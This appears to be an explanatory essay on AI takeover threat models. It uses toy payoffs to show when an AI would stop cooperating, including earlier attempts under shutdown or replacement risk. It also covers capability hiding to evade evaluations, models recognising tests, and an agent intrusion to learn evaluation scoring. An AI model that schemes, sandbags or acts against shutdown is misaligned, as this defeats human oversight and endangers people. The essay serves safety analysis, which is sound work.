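If the AI's chance of success would rise from 60% now to 95% next year, acting now is worth 600 and waiting is worth 912.5, so the AI keeps helping. If the chance is already 95% and would rise only to 96%, acting now is worth 950 and waiting is worth 922, so it acts. With a 95% chance now, it would wait only if next year's chance were above 98.9%.

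The switch therefore depends more on how fast the AI's chances are improving than on how good they already are. In the bargaining model, exchange stops working once the AI is independent enough. An AI with a 60% chance might have passed that point and already be able to manage without people, yet keep helping for another year because its chances are improving so quickly.

Now suppose people might shut the AI down or replace it before next year, whatever it does. If it waits, it still gets 10 for this year's help but may never get to make its attempt.

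| Chance of success now | Chance next year | Chance of shutdown first | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 0% | 600 | 912.5 | Wait |
| 95% | 96% | 0% | 950 | 922 | Act |
| 60% | 95% | 30% | 600 | 642 | Wait |
| 60% | 95% | 40% | 600 | 551.5 | Act |
| 5% | 95% | 100% | 50 | 10 | Act |

An AI with a 60% chance of success now and a 95% chance next year stops waiting once the risk of shutdown passes about 35%. An AI that is certain to be replaced will try at any chance above 1%, since it has almost nothing to lose. A developer who releases a new model every few months may therefore provoke attempts that come earlier but are less capable and easier to stop. If the successor had the same goals, replacement would matter much less to the AI, because the successor could make the attempt instead.

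This is consistent with the cleaner fish behaving better when the plate left quickly, because the plate left only if the fish cheated. A partner has a reason to behave well if cheating would end the relationship, but loses that reason if the relationship will end anyway. The roving cleaner is in roughly the second situation, since it will probably not see the client again however well it behaves.

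People could also make retirement less of a loss for the AI by promising it something afterwards, but only if it believes the promise. If it believed a promise worth 300 after its replacement, waiting would be worth 10 + 0.95 × 300, or 295. It would then prefer an attempt only if its chance of success were above 29.5%, instead of 1%.

### Promises about later terms

The AI has the same difficulty making promises to people. While it still needs them, it might sincerely offer to share resources generously forever. Once it is more powerful, it can get better terms, and people know this when they decide whether to let it gain that power.

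Mohseni models this with two periods. In the first, people and the AI reach an agreement. People can then halt the move to a more capable and independent AI and keep the first agreement, or let the move go ahead and bargain again. They halt if they expect the second agreement to leave them worse off than the first. Halting can leave both sides worse off, since a richer second period might have offered terms both would have preferred. If the AI could commit in advance to giving people a share, they would halt only when no such terms existed.

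A moderately aligned AI can need such a promise more than a less aligned one does. In Mohseni's worked example, capability rises fifty-fold between the periods, and the AI may end up with any of 1,681 combinations of independence and bargaining power. The table shows how often people stop a transition that could have benefited both sides, for different values of α, the weight the AI gives to people's payoff.

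| Alignment α | Share of cases with a wasteful halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | 0% |

At an α of 0.8, the AI leaves people all the resources in the first period, so they have a lot to protect. But it does not care enough to stay that generous when it is fifty times as capable. People therefore have more reason to halt than they would with an AI that had offered them less to begin with. The values of α depend on the units of payoff.

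A device that binds the AI would have to keep working even if the AI later outthinks whoever enforces it. Mohseni also points out that the device's terms are themselves subject to bargaining, so people will get better terms if they settle them while they can still halt the transition.

### Hiding capability

To halt an AI in time, people have to know how capable it is. In Mohseni's model of concealment, an AI may or may not be highly capable and may or may not be aligned, and the two traits are independent. People run an evaluation and then either halt the AI or let it continue. They would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because on average the harm from misaligned ones outweighs the benefit from aligned ones.

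A highly capable AI can pretend to be weaker. If V is what it gains from continuing and η is the chance that the evaluation catches the pretence, hiding is worthwhile whenever it costs the AI less than

(1 − η)V

If continuing is worth 100 to the AI and evaluators catch 40% of pretenders, the AI will hide its ability whenever the cost of hiding is below 60. Aligned AIs also hide their ability, because they too would be halted if they showed it, and they want to continue partly because they expect to do people good. Concealment is therefore not evidence of misalignment in this model, and an evaluation that finds no dangerous ability does not rule it out.

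The result holds only if highly capable AIs are uncommon enough for people to keep trusting a low score. Suppose people gain 10 from continuing with a weak AI and lose 30 on average from continuing with a highly capable one, and the catch rate is again 40%. People will then accept a low score as long as fewer than about 36% of AIs are highly capable.

Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable AI a reason to hide its ability by doing badly in the tests. The model assumes that the AI knows the rule, can control how it performs and wants to continue. If any of these assumptions were false, the AI would show its real ability.

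### Why a good record says little

Suppose that before seeing a system at work, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that it is waiting for an opportunity. If a trustworthy system is certain to help throughout the next year and a waiting one has a 95% chance of doing so, a year of good service lowers that estimate only to about 19%. If the observer instead thinks there is a 20% chance of a careless fault, and such a fault has an even chance of showing up within the year, the same good service lowers the estimate to about 11%.

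An AI's continued helpfulness is good evidence that it lacks faults that would have appeared by now, but weak evidence that it isn't planning to exploit people later. Like a well-meaning AI, one with such a plan has reason to help while it expects its position to improve. Observing the AI when it believes that it could exploit people successfully and that nobody is watching would be far more informative, but evaluators can seldom arrange this safely.

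### Whether models behave differently in tests

This matters more because AI models can often tell a test from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge which transcripts came from tests. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges. So models that are now more than a year old already did much better than chance.

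In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to study whether models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. The researchers found evidence that this belief itself reduced covert actions, which became more common without it. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the model believing it was being tested.

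There is also evidence that models can hide ability. Mohseni cites a 2025 paper in which Teun van der Weij and colleagues got language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests. The researchers induced this behaviour, so the paper doesn't show that models would do it on their own.

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

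METR did not find that the models were waiting for an opportunity, but its reason for thinking the risk is low would also apply to a model that was waiting for one. In the toy example, an AI with little chance of success helps people whether or not it cares about them, which becomes less reassuring as AI becomes more capable.

### The case against expecting betrayal

The toy example assumes that an AI's goal stays the same from one year to the next. Current models may have no goals that last that long. A model's behaviour can change a great deal with its instructions, and many copies of it work only on their current task. A model without a stable goal has no reason to help for a year in order to gain a reward later.

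Good behaviour in tests does not require such a goal either. If training has rewarded a model for behaving carefully in situations that look like tests, it may do so without a plan, as a phage responds to DNA damage. The tests would still be misleading, but this would not mean that the model was waiting for a chance to take control. Researchers could try to distinguish a fixed response from planning by changing only what a model believes about its future, for example whether its developer will replace it next week. Only a planner's behaviour should change. A weakness of this experiment is that a planner might recognise it as another test.

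Impatient systems should also give people some warning, because they would make early attempts that often failed. If the AI in the toy example discounted next year's takeover by half, waiting for a 95% chance would be worth 485, and it would act at 60%. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have mainly been trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. That is closer to a system pursuing its current task by any available means than to one waiting for a better opportunity. This is only mildly reassuring, because developers are working to make AI pursue longer tasks, which reward patience.

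Even an AI with lasting goals might prefer to keep cooperating. People protect bees because pollination is hard to replace, and they mostly avoid jellyfish instead of trying to wipe them out. Greater ability makes trade, avoidance and conflict all easier, so it does not by itself make conflict the best choice. In the toy example, helping for ever is worth 10 / 0.05, or 200, so an AI that never expected its chance of success to exceed 20% would never attempt a takeover. If people could raise the yearly value of cooperation from 10 to 50, helping for ever would be worth 1,000, as much as a takeover that was certain to succeed.

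Cooperation is also the better choice for an AI that wants little. An AI that valued a takeover at 150 would keep helping even if it were sure to win. The 1,000 in the example represents an AI that wants far more than people would give it, and people can keep such an AI cooperative only by keeping its chances of winning low.
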